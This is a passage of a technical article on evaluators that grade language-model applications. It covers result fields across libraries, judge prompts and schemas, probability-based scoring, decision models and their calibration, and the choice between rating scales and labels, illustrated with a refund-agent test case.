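# Evaluators that score language model applications with labels and explanations

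## What an evaluator takes in and what it returns

An evaluator is a function that takes an application's output and returns a verdict on it. The verdict can be a number (a score), a category from a fixed list (a label), a written reason (an explanation), or a combination of these. Teams that build applications on large language models need evaluators because the applications produce free text. The same correct advice can be worded in many ways, a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, and a small change to the application's instructions can alter its reply to every request. Few teams have enough people to reread several hundred replies after each change.

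Researchers in translation and summarization have long graded text automatically. Their standard tools, BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a human-written text, so a good paraphrase scores badly. Metrics built on pretrained language models followed from about 2019. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) lists BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET among them, and then asks ChatGPT itself for a grade. Two other 2023 papers made language models common as graders. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and criteria, had it write its own evaluation steps, and then had it fill in a form with a score. On a benchmark of news summaries, these scores had an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.514, where 1 would mean the same ordering. UniEval, the best of the trained metrics, came close at 0.474, while three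 variants of ROUGE scored between 0.165 and 0.205. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge of answers to 80 open-ended two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4's preferences matched those of human experts in 85% of votes, and the experts matched one another in 81%.

### One test case from start to finish

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and can send money or store credit through a payment tool. Under the shop's policy, customers can get money back on their card within 30 days of delivery, store credit from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. The team has caught the current agent, version A, promising refunds that the policy forbids. They have therefore written version B, with new instructions, and want to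 know whether it is better before releasing it to customers.

The team keeps a dataset of 200 test cases. One contains the message "My kettle came 45 days ago and I never opened it. Can I have my money back?" It also contains a reference answer, which the team treats as correct: no refund to the card, but store credit until day 60. A test program sends the message to version A, which replies that of course it will return the full $40 to the customer's card, since the kettle is unopened, and adds a link to the returns form.

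Three evaluators now assess this reply. The first is a judge, an evaluator that uses a language model to reach its verdict. It compares the reply with the reference answer and returns "incorrect". Another judge grades the tone and returns "polite". The third is a code evaluator, a few lines of ordinary code that search for a link to the returns form and find one. The program stores the three results with the reply and goes on to the next test case. After the last case, the team has an experiment, which consists of one version of the application run over one dataset, with every evaluator's result for every output. The team then runs version B on the same 200 cases as a separate experiment.

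An evaluator's verdict depends on the information it receives. In Arize's evaluation library, Phoenix, the built-in correctness judge takes the request and the reply, according to the company's *Evals*. The faithfulness judge also takes the documents on which the reply should be based. Unless someone supplies the policy or the reference answer, a judge given the kettle message and version A's reply may well pass the reply, because nothing in its input shows that this shop stops card refunds at day 30.

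Someone also has to connect the stored data to the evaluator's inputs. Databricks describes three steps for an evaluator in MLflow, a platform for tracking machine-learning applications: pull the needed fields from the recorded run, assess them, and attach the result to that run. Mistakes in the first step are easy to miss. On the Langfuse platform, for instance, an evaluator that runs on live data receives a single recorded operation, such as one model call. According to Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, it does not load the operations nested under that one, so it sees their contents only if the application has copied them into the parent operation. An evaluator that receives only the final reply about the kettle cannot tell whether the agent sent the $40.

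### The result record

The correctness judge's full result for the kettle, with Phoenix's field names, could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "correctness",
  "score": 0.0,
  "label": "incorrect",
  "explanation": "The reply promises $40 back to the card. The kettle arrived 45 days ago and card refunds end at day 30. The customer can have store credit only.",
  "direction": "maximize",
  "kind": "llm",
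  "metadata": {
    "judge_model": "model name and version",
    "judge_prompt": "refund-correctness, version 3",
    "test_case": "refund-017",
    "agent_version": "A"
  }
}
```

The name identifies the quality under test. It needs to be unique because if two evaluators in Phoenix return results with the same name, the later result overwrites the earlier one in the output table.

Scores exist so that a team can average them. If "correct" is worth 1 and "incorrect" 0, an agent with 150 correct replies out of 200 averages 0.75, which is also its share of correct replies. A third label makes the average harder to interpret. If "partially correct" is worth 0.5, a second agent with 100 correct and 100 partially correct replies also averages 0.75, but the first agent misled 50 customers and the second perhaps none. Counting the replies under each label shows this difference.

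Labels also clarify what a numeric score means. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of a vendor-neutral standard for the data that software emits about itself, points out that a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. It also recommends that a label have few possible values. Counting labels is of little use when a field contains a hundred different ones.

A person reads the explanation, usually after a surprising score. In the kettle example, it cites the 30-day rule, which a developer can check against the policy in a few seconds. But nothing in the record ensures that the explanation and the score agree. MLflow's *Feedback Concepts* shows a sample result with a score of 0.85, although the judge's explanation is that the response got three of four key facts right, which would be 0.75. The missing fact may have been minor, but the record doesn't show whether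 it was.

A score's direction records whether higher is better. Phoenix once had a hallucination evaluator that gave 1 to an invented answer, so lower was better. Arize has since deprecated it in favor of the faithfulness evaluator, which gives 1 to an answer that the documents support. A chart that joined the two series without regard to direction would show a sharp fall or rise even if the answers had not changed. In Arize's *Code Evaluators*, lower is also better for edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. For some measures, neither direction is better. Phoenix marks its refusal evaluator "neutral" because it detects only whether the application declined a request, and declining can be right or wrong, as when the shop should decline a card refund on day 45 but not on day 10.

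The last two fields, kind and metadata, record where the verdict came from. Kind is "code", "llm" or "human". Metadata holds anything else a later reader may need, especially the judge's model and prompt version. These details matter when a team compares experiments. If someone changed the judge's model between the runs of versions A and B, that change may explain part of the difference in scores. This can happen without anyone editing the evaluator, since a Langfuse project has a default judge model, and changing it switches every evaluator that relies on the default.

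Most of these fields are common across libraries, but their names differ. The names below are current as of December 2026. The names for Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation library, come from UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. The names for the LangSmith platform come from the feedback format published by its maker, LangChain. A dash means the documented record has no such field.

| Field | Phoenix | Inspect AI | LangSmith | MLflow |
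|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `name` | – | `key` | `name` |
| Score | `score` | `value` | `score` | `value` |
| Label | `label` | `value` | `value` | `value` |
| Explanation | `explanation` | `explanation` | `comment` | `rationale` |
| Direction | `direction` | – | – | – |
| Kind | `kind` | – | `feedback_source` | `source` |
| Metadata | `metadata` | `metadata` | `feedback_source.metadata` | `metadata` |

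Inspect AI and MLflow put either a number or a label in `value`, while LangSmith uses `value` for categories and `score` for numbers. Inspect AI then converts labels to numbers by a fixed rule. "C" (correct) becomes 1, "P" (partial) becomes 0.5, and "I" (incorrect), "N" (no answer) and any other label become 0. If an evaluator returns "pass", every passing reply therefore counts as a failure unless the team specifies how to convert that label.

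Some libraries add their own fields. Inspect AI's `answer` holds the part of the output that the evaluator compared, which makes a wrong verdict much easier to trace. LangSmith's `correction` is for what the value should have been. MLflow has an `error` field for evaluations that failed, for example because the judge's provider refused further requests.

A judge sometimes returns text with no readable verdict, so an evaluator needs a rule for these cases. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes failures by the application from failures by the judge. If the application's reply lacks a required answer format, it counts as incorrect. If the judge's output is unreadable, Inspect AI stores an unscored result and leaves it out of the average. Suppose 150 of the shop's 200 replies are correct and the judge returns an unreadable verdict on 10 of the other 50. Leaving those 10 out gives 150/190,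 or 0.79, while counting them as zeros gives 0.75 and penalizes the agent for the judge's failure. Leaving them out seems right, but if the judge fails mostly on long, tangled conversations, the average covers an easier set of cases than the dataset contains. The number of unscored results should therefore be reported with the average.

### Code, judges and people

Code evaluators cost almost nothing to run and always return the same result for the same input. Databricks' *LLM Judges and Scorers* assigns them measures such as response time, the amount of text the model processed, and exact matches. The shop could use one to check that the amount in the payment log is the amount the policy allows. But code is bad at judging meaning. An exact-match check fails "you can have credit until the 60th day" if the stored answer is "store credit is available until day 60". Looser checks can pass replies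 that should fail. Inspect AI's `includes` evaluator passes any output that contains the target text, so with "store credit" as the target it would pass "No need to settle for store credit, we'll refund you in full."

A judge can handle both of those replies. Langfuse puts the cost of a typical judge verdict at $0.01 to $0.10. The shop's two judges produce 400 verdicts per experiment, so each run of a version costs between $4 and $40. That is cheap enough to repeat daily, but not after every small edit. A judge's verdicts are also less repeatable than those of code, because a language model normally picks its words with some randomness. Liu and colleagues used this randomness to estimate the probabilities behind GPT-4's scores, which were not then available. They asked for each score 20 times and estimated the probabilities from the spread. Teams can reduce the randomness and constrain the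 form of the judge's output, but next year's model may still return a different verdict for the same prompt.

Human reviewers can take in anything a person can understand, including things nobody thought to write into the criteria, but they are slow and expensive. For their comparison, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and collected about 3,000 votes. Human verdicts are not fully repeatable either. The 81% agreement among experts excludes ties, and when ties counted, agreement on the first part of each question fell to 63%. When people disagreed with GPT-4's choice, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and they were willing to switch in 34% of cases. Teams still test their judges against a person's considered verdict, mainly because the judge is meant to stand in for that verdict.

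Code, judges and people can all fill in the same record. Langfuse's *Scores* describes one data object for human annotations, judge verdicts, program checks and feedback from end users. If a reviewer at the shop labels version A's kettle reply, that label is stored with the judge's label for the same output, and a simple query finds every reply on which the two disagree.

### One output or two, before release or after

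The judges described so far grade one output at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge instead receives one request with two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. LangSmith's record of a comparison has one key, a score for each run compared, and either a shared comment or one for each run.

Pairwise comparison is better than single scores at detecting small differences, since two replies may both earn a 4 out of 5 when one is noticeably kinder or clearer. Zheng and colleagues also expect single scores to shift more than preferences do when the judge's model changes. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from one for two versions to 45 for ten. Judges can also favor a reply for its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.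 Both are 2023 models, and the test was deliberately hard. Asking twice, once in each order, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree addresses this problem but doubles the cost.

A more basic problem with pairwise comparison is that it ranks two versions without establishing that either is fit to release. Suppose version A of the refund agent promises the kettle's owner the full $40 on their card and version B promises $20. Both replies break the policy, but a pairwise judge may reasonably prefer B because its error costs the shop less. A team with a fixed standard of correctness therefore needs single-output grades, whether or not it also collects preferences. Single-output grades can also replace comparisons to some extent. On the first part of each question, GPT-4's single scores, once converted into preferences, agreed with its direct comparisons in 97% of the cases where neither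 method gave a tie.

The kettle example takes place before release, on stored requests. Teams also run evaluators on live traffic, and sometimes the same evaluator works in both settings. The tone judge does because it needs only the reply, but the correctness judge also needs a reference answer, which live requests don't have. Langfuse makes the expected output available only in experiments. To check correctness in live conversations, the shop would have to give a judge the refund policy and the order's delivery date and have it work out the right answer, which is harder than comparing two texts.

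At Langfuse's prices, running one judge on 10,000 live conversations a day would cost $100 to $1,000 daily, so teams commonly grade a sample. A 5% sample would cost $5 to $50 a day, but it will miss most instances of any rare mistake. A live verdict also usually comes too late to help the customer, who has already read the reply. But live traffic includes requests that nobody on the team would have invented, such as a refund on half of a two-kettle order. Once a reviewer has worked out the right answer, the team can add that request to the dataset as test case 201.

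## How a judge turns an output into a label and a score

A judge is mostly ordinary software around one call to a language model. The software collects the texts to compare, writes them into a prompt, and sends the prompt with a list of allowed labels. It then reads the label in the model's reply, looks up that label's score, and stores the result. Only the choice of label needs a language model, but a mistake in any other step can also produce a wrong verdict.

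### One call, step by step

The shop's correctness judge starts from a template, which is a prompt with gaps for the data:

```text
You are checking a reply from an online shop's support agent.

BEGIN DATA
Request: {request}
Reply to check: {reply}
Reference answer: {reference}
END DATA

Treat the reference answer as correct. Compare what the reply offers the
customer with what the reference answer offers. Ignore tone and wording.

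The judge labels a reply "correct" if it offers the same remedy as the reference answer and any amount or deadline it gives agrees with that answer. It labels any other reply "incorrect", including one that does not answer the request.

Explain your decision in one or two sentences, then give the label.
```

The names in braces are the template's variables, and a mapping specifies where the program finds the text for each. Here `request` comes from the message in the test case, `reply` from the last message in the agent's recorded run, and `reference` from the reference answer in the test case. For the kettle, the filled prompt contains the customer's question, version A's promise of $40, and the reference answer that only store credit is available.

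The program sends this prompt with a schema, a machine-readable description of the form that the reply must take:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "explanation": { "type": "string" },
    "label": { "type": "string", "enum": ["correct", "incorrect"] }
  },
  "required": ["explanation", "label"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line lists the only permitted labels. A team could add or replace labels without changing any of the steps. The explanation comes before the label, so the model writes its reasons first.

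When the reply arrives, the program parses it into its two fields and finds the label "incorrect". It looks up the score in a separate table, `{"correct": 1, "incorrect": 0}`, and stores 0 with the label and the explanation. Phoenix's classification evaluator works the same way. According to Arize's *Custom LLM Evaluators*, if a team lists labels without values, the result has a label but no score. The values aren't in the prompt, so a team that later changes a label's value from 0.5 to 0.3 can recompute every old score without calling the model again.

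### Keeping the reply inside the schema

Without a schema, correct formatting depends on the model following instructions. Ralev (2026), in *An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling*, describes a judge that had to write its verdicts in JSON (the notation of the schema above), so small formatting errors could break a run.

Constrained decoding prevents most such errors. A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally picks the next token from all of them. Under constrained decoding, the software first removes every token that would break the schema. After the kettle judge writes the opening quotation mark of its label, for example, only tokens that can start "correct" or "incorrect" remain.

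In tool calling, a related method, the developer describes a function with a name and typed arguments, and the model replies with arguments for that function instead of prose. A judge's function need not do anything, because its arguments are the verdict. Some providers enforce the argument types by removing tokens, as described above. Others rely on the model's training, so the program still has to check the arguments. Phoenix uses structured output or tool calling, depending on what the model supports.

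Either method can ensure a valid label, but the label can still be wrong, because "correct" and "incorrect" both fit the schema. The documented guarantee for the constrained classifier in Synalinks, a library for building language-model programs, covers only validity. The schema can also hide a problem. Suppose a reply offers store credit but gives the wrong deadline, and the model gives the next word "partially" a probability of 0.6, "correct" 0.3 and "incorrect" 0.1. The schema rules out "partially", and the software rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. The judge will probably return "correct", and the record won't show that "partially" was more likely before the schema excluded it.

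### Wrong inputs and failed calls

A mapping error can produce a full set of valid verdicts on the wrong text. If `reply` and `reference` both point to the reference answer, the judge compares that answer with itself and passes every case, which looks suspicious. Swapping the two fields is harder to notice because most labels stay the same, since two texts that disagree still disagree in the other order. The error shows only in the explanations, where the judge writes that the "reply" offers store credit when the customer should get $40.

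Blank fields are more misleading when comparing versions. If version B stores its last message under a new name and the program leaves the missing field blank, the judge fails all 200 replies and version B looks useless. The program can avoid this by stopping when a field is missing. Storing the filled prompts also helps, because a developer who reads five of them will notice the empty line after "Reply to check".

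Truncation is harder to spot because the remaining text looks normal. If a platform cuts long replies to fit a limit, the judge may read a correct account of the store-credit rule and miss the last sentence, which says that the agent has refunded the card anyway. The program can measure the text before sending it and record an error when it's too long.

Other calls return no verdict. The provider's servers may be overloaded, or the model may refuse to assess a message full of threats. The model can also reach its output limit halfway through the explanation. Constrained decoding doesn't prevent this, because the output can consist entirely of permitted tokens and still end before the label. Retrying usually resolves temporary faults. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists separate error codes for overload and for traffic that grows too quickly, and either error may include a waiting time. A refusal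 is likely to recur, so another judge or a person has to grade the message.

Suppose some calls still have no verdict after the retries, and all of them are for version B, whose longer replies overflow the judge's input limit:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged "correct" | 140 | 126 |
| Judged "incorrect" | 60 | 44 |
| Failed calls | 0 | 30 |
| Pass rate with failed calls as zeros | 70% | 63% |
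| Pass rate with failed calls dropped | 70% | 74% |

Version B is 7 points worse under one rule and 4 points better under the other. Its pass rate on the full dataset could be anywhere from 63%, if all 30 missing verdicts were "incorrect", to 78%, if all were "correct". No rule for missing values can settle which version is better, so the team has to fix the input limit and grade the 30 replies. It can find those replies only if the program stored the failures as errors, because a stored 0 looks the same as a verdict of "incorrect".

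### Scores from probabilities

A single label does not show how close the decision was. If the model gave "correct" a probability of 0.51, the reply scores 1, exactly as it would at 0.99. A judge can use the probabilities themselves by multiplying each label's value by its probability and adding the results:

expected score = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If the judge has a 0.7 chance of answering "correct" and a 0.3 chance of answering "incorrect", the expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, whereas the single label "correct" gives a score of 1.

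G-Eval introduced probability-weighted scoring for language-model judges in 2023. The paper reported that models asked for a grade from 1 to 5 return whole numbers and often repeat the same one, which leaves many outputs tied. Averaging the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, can break these ties. Suppose two summaries both receive a 4. If the probabilities for the first are 0.3 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, its score is 3.8. If the probabilities for the second are 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5, its score is 4.4.

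Version A's promise to refund the kettle either follows the policy or breaks it, so an expected score of 0.7 reflects the model's uncertainty about which, not how correct the reply is. If "partially correct" is worth 0.5, a reply that the judge confidently gives that label scores the same as one it considers equally likely to be wholly right or wholly wrong. The separate probabilities are therefore worth storing along with their weighted sum.

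The arithmetic assumes that the label probabilities add up to 1, but those of an ordinary language model generally don't. As *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains, the probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and some of the total always goes to other text. Suppose "correct" has a probability of 0.63, "incorrect" has 0.27, and everything else the model could write has the remaining 0.10. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.7 and 0.3. Ralev's revised judge doesn't need this division. It picks whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable, so it can't fail by producing malformed JSON.

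Many current models do not provide token probabilities. According to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position for its small model GPT-6 Luna, and none if the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's models provide none. Five tokens are usually enough for two labels but can't cover a nine-point scale. Even where probabilities are available, an explanation written before the label changes what they measure. Once the judge has written "card refunds end at day 30", the probability of "incorrect" will be near 1, however close the decision was beforehand.

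A team without access to token probabilities can sample the judge repeatedly, as G-Eval did with GPT-4, or have it state its confidence as a number. *JEV versus LLMs* cites a 2023 finding that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples. But it also cites later work in which reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) reports that stated values bunch near the top of the scale and separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

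### Decision models

Since September 2026, several companies have sold decision models, which take a text, a question and a fixed set of answer labels, and return a probability for each label without generating any text. The startup TypeSafe launched the first commercial one, Jev, on September 14 (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI have since released their own.

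OpenAI's version is the Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna. It entered public beta on October 6 and became generally available on October 22. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes three types of question. A predicate returns the probability that a condition is true, such as "the reply offers the same remedy as the reference answer". A choice selects one of the developer's options, such as "correct" or "incorrect". A score rates the input against ordered levels in a rubric, which would suit the shop's tone judge. One request can hold up to 400 questions, so the shop could check correctness and tone together.

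OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that the API is up to ten times as fast as GPT-6 Luna through its usual text interface. Willison's *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026) reported at the beta's launch that input costs 10 cents per million tokens and output is free. If the shop's filled prompt is about 600 tokens long, grading 200 replies takes 120,000 tokens and costs 1.2 cents. At Langfuse's prices, a typical judge would cost $2 to $20 for the same work. Most of that saving comes from the small model, and little from the decision format. When GPT-6 Luna writes text, input costs the same and output costs 50 cents per million tokens. If it wrote 80 tokens per case, with no extra reasoning, it would grade the 200 replies and explain each verdict for about 2 cents.

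Arize lets any of Phoenix's classification evaluators run on a decision model, but the result never includes an explanation. Its metadata contains the probabilities and, if the provider reports one, a separate confidence value. In a sample from Arize's documentation, the label "incorrect" has a probability of 0.98 and a confidence of 0.96, so a threshold meant for one should not be applied to the other. If the model refuses to classify a reply, Phoenix records an error for that evaluation.

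Arize also warns that decision models cannot reason step by step. It recommends them for judgments that can be read straight from the text, such as relevance or toxicity, and calls them unreliable for answers that need a calculation, where their probabilities can be "confidently wrong". Refund cases can easily need one. If the customer writes that the kettle came 45 days ago, the number is already in the text. But if the record shows delivery on March 17 and a request on May 1, someone must count the days before applying the 30-day rule. The shop can count them in ordinary code and put "45 days since delivery" into the prompt, or give such cases to a judge that reasons in text.

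### How well the probabilities match accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct. One common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by probability, finds the gap between mean probability and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. Another, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gave 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25. Lower is better on both measures.

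Several tests appeared within weeks of the first releases. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared 13 decision models on about 1,270 questions each. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.071 for OpenAI's Luna Decisions to 0.178 for Solar Decide Flash. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) had Jev sort customers' messages into 77 categories, which is closer to the shop's task.

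| Test | Model | Answers counted | Probability given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Jev | 877 at 0.90 or more | 0.982 on average | 98.3% |
| Medical questions | Luna Decisions | 979 at 0.90 or more | 0.90 or more | 97.3% |
| Medical questions | Solar Decide | 1,017 at 0.90 or more | 0.979 on average | 89.2% |
| Banking messages | Jev | all 1,232 | 0.881 on average | 79.5% |

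Jev and Solar Decide gave nearly the same probabilities on the medical questions, but Solar Decide was wrong about six times as often. Jev's high probabilities were accurate on those questions, but it was overconfident on the banking messages, mainly in the middle of its range. Its answers at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, while those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. Islam also cites an audit of Jev on Texas police crash reports, where it was underconfident, giving probabilities that were not extreme enough.

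Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that such differences are unavoidable. Calibration depends on the data as well as the model, and a vendor's model returns the same probability for the same input whichever company sends it. Real models make larger errors on some kinds of input than on others, so their calibration changes with the mix of inputs. A model that gave the exact probability for every possible input would be an exception and stay calibrated on any mix. Islam's results fit Molas's conclusion.

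It is also unclear how much the special training adds. TypeSafe says it trained Jev for calibration, but *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) found that an ordinary language model's plain output probabilities were better calibrated than Jev's. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) compared a decision model with 2 billion parameters to the ordinary model it was built from. The decision model had a lower calibration error (0.088 against 0.104), but the error of an ordinary model twice its size was 0.013 lower than the decision model's.

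A team can correct the probabilities with a calibration set, which contains outputs that have both a human label and the judge's verdict. The simplest method is temperature scaling. For two labels, it divides the log-odds of each probability by one number, the temperature, chosen to fit the human labels. With a temperature of 1.5, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.81, and 0.5 stays the same. Islam found that 50 labeled messages were enough to cut the median calibration error on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and that 400 cut it only to 0.058. Temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 0, which the model gave to the right category in 6.2% of the banking messages.

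A well-calibrated judge can still be useless. If 75% of the shop's replies are correct, a judge that returned 0.75 for every reply would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell good replies from bad ones. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues more generally that calibration is largely separate from a model's ability to detect its own errors.

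A judge can also have the reverse problem, which is easier to fix: it separates good replies from bad ones well, but its probabilities are too low or too high. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a failure probability of 0.40 to every failure and 0.10 to every acceptable run. The usual threshold of 0.50 would catch no failures, but a threshold of 0.30 would catch them all. Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 human-labeled conversations from an apartment-leasing agent, and OpenAI's model was the best at separating failures from the rest. Three of the six had a threshold at which they caught at least 80% of the failures and at least 80% of the conversations they flagged were real failures. Husain and Saha recommend using some of the labeled conversations to choose the threshold and the others to measure the result.

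The shop can also use the probabilities to decide which verdicts to check again. *System X* (2026) describes a method called JEV-as-a-Judge, which accepts a decision model's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a judge that reasons in text. On the medical questions, Luna Decisions gave 77% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 2.7% of those were wrong. At the same rates, the shop would accept 154 of its 200 verdicts, about four of them wrong, and send 46 to a slower judge or a person. The error rate for refund replies may differ from the rate for exam questions, so the shop would need people to label some of the accepted verdicts to measure it.

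## Choosing labels, scales and rubrics

Before a team can use a judge's verdicts, it has to decide what form they should take. Suppose version B answers the kettle's owner, "Card refunds end after 30 days, but I can give you store credit." The remedy is right, but the reply leaves out the day-60 deadline. Five common formats treat that omission differently:

| Format | What the judge must decide | Possible verdict | What the verdict loses |
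|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | Is the reply acceptable? | "acceptable" | The missing deadline |
| Unordered labels | What kind of reply is this? | "offers credit" | Whether it is a good reply of that kind |
| Ordered labels | How fully does it meet the standard? | "partly correct" | Which part is missing |
| 1-to-10 rating | Where does it fall on the scale? | 7 | The reason it isn't a 6 or an 8 |
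| Checklist | Does it meet each criterion? | remedy yes, deadline no | Anything not on the list |

Every boundary between two neighboring verdicts needs a definition. Two labels have one boundary and three ordered labels have two, but a 1-to-10 rating has nine. Arize's sample prompt for rating spelling and grammar from 1 to 10 describes five of the scores, but not 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9. In the sample result, the judge gives a 2 because it found two errors in "10 words", although the text has 12 words.

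Unordered labels avoid this problem but don't translate naturally into numbers. In *Categorical LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, Pakzad (2026) suggests marking support replies as resolved, needing follow-up or escalated. Escalation is the right result if the kettle gave its owner an electric shock, so scoring "escalated" as 0 would penalize good replies. The shop should instead compare each label with the correct one for that case.

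### What an average hides

Ordered labels are easy to convert to numbers, as in Arize's example of good = 1, neutral = 0.5 and bad = 0. Suppose 100 of version A's replies are good and 100 are bad, while all 200 of version B's are neutral. Both versions average 0.5, although A fails half its customers and B may fail none.

The ranking also depends on the value chosen for neutral. For the same replies, version A wins by 0.5 to 0.4 if neutral is worth 0.4, but version B wins by 0.6 to 0.5 if neutral is worth 0.6. Setting neutral to 0.5 treats turning a bad reply into a neutral one as exactly as valuable as turning a neutral reply into a good one. That is unlikely to be true for the shop, since a bad reply may promise $40 that the policy forbids, while a neutral one may only be vague. Averaging scores from 1 to 10 similarly treats all nine steps as equally valuable.

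With two labels, any pair of values that puts "correct" above "incorrect" ranks the versions in the same order. With three or more, the ranking can depend on the values chosen, so the team should check whether it stays the same under other plausible values.

### Experiments on rating scales

Arize, which sells evaluation software, ran an early test of numeric scores. Evan Jolley and a co-author misspelled a varying share of the words in a passage and asked GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral for a score from 0 to 10, where 3 meant that 30% of the words were wrong. They took the median of several trials at each error rate. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. Claude sometimes gave scores of 1 to 4 when the true rate was 80%. Mixtral, the smallest model, came closest to the correct scores. When the score was meant to show the share of sentences expressing sadness,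 GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage above 30%.

The models are old, and the task was mostly counting, which a few lines of code do better. The experiment didn't test labels, so it showed a weakness of ratings but not that labels were any better. Arize returned to the question in September 2025 with newer models, including GPT-5-nano. In *Testing Binary vs Score Evals on the Latest Models*, Chavali found that numeric scores had become somewhat more consistent but still bunched into broad bands. Binary labels and letter grades gave more repeatable results and agreed better with human annotations, but they made coarser distinctions.

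Independent evidence is less clear. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on three scales. The researchers compared the average human and model scores using an agreement statistic that equals 1 when the two sets of scores are identical.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
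|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but each of the three scales did best on at least one benchmark. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of those results may be due to chance. The choice of judge mattered more than the scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people ranged from 0.596 with a small Mistral model as judge to 0.816 with GPT-4o.

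These results don't settle how many steps a scale should have, because Li and colleagues tested no two-label condition and allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. However, 0–100 beat 0–10 in the pooled results, which casts doubt on a simple rule in Arize's *Evaluator Best Practices* that ranks 1–100 below 1–10, 1–10 below 1–5, and 1–5 below 1–3.

### The case for more steps and the case for two

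The main argument for a finer scale is that it can detect changes that don't alter the label. Suppose all of version A's replies are polite but curt, and all of version B's are polite and warm. A tone judge with the labels "polite" and "rude" rates both versions 100% polite, while a five-point judge might average 3 for A and 4 for B. Li and colleagues also cite studies from 2018 and 2019 in which people rating generated text were more consistent on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. Arize recommends labels but concedes in *Evaluation Types* that two labels can't capture nuance. Pakzad (2026), in *Boolean LLM-as-a-Judge Scores*, matches the type of score to the question, with true or false for whether a request is out of scope and a number for something continuous, such as helpfulness.

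hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* argues for two labels because a reviewer can use a middle value to hide uncertainty, and because a forced choice saves the time spent debating whether something is a 3 or a 4. Arize adds a reason specific to language models. A judge grades each reply in a fresh call, with no record of what it scored a 4 last time, so only the prompt can keep its scale steady. The evidence closest to the shop's case comes from the grocery company Instacart, which tested both formats on a support chatbot in 2025. sysdesign-wiki's *Binary vs. graded LLM scoring* reports that the team chose true/false verdicts because they were more consistent and closer to human judgment.

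Two labels are the better choice for the shop's correctness judge because the refund policy already separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Tone has no such clear division, so a five-point scale may be worth the effort there if the team can describe all five points and people can apply them consistently.

A checklist combines yes/no judgments with a graded score. Instead of a 1-to-5 rating for factual accuracy, hamel.dev suggests checking separately for each of five expected facts and reporting, for example, that a reply contains four of them. Arize points out that five yes/no criteria can produce 32 combinations. If each criterion counts equally, there are only six possible totals, from 0 to 5, so recording only the total loses the detail about which criteria the reply met.

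### Checklists with points

Some criteria matter more than others, and some describe faults. A weighted rubric gives each criterion a number of points, with negative points for faults. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, is a well-documented example. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes its scoring, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each a value between -10 and 10, excluding zero. A judge decides separately whether the answer meets each one. The score is then

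score = points for all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

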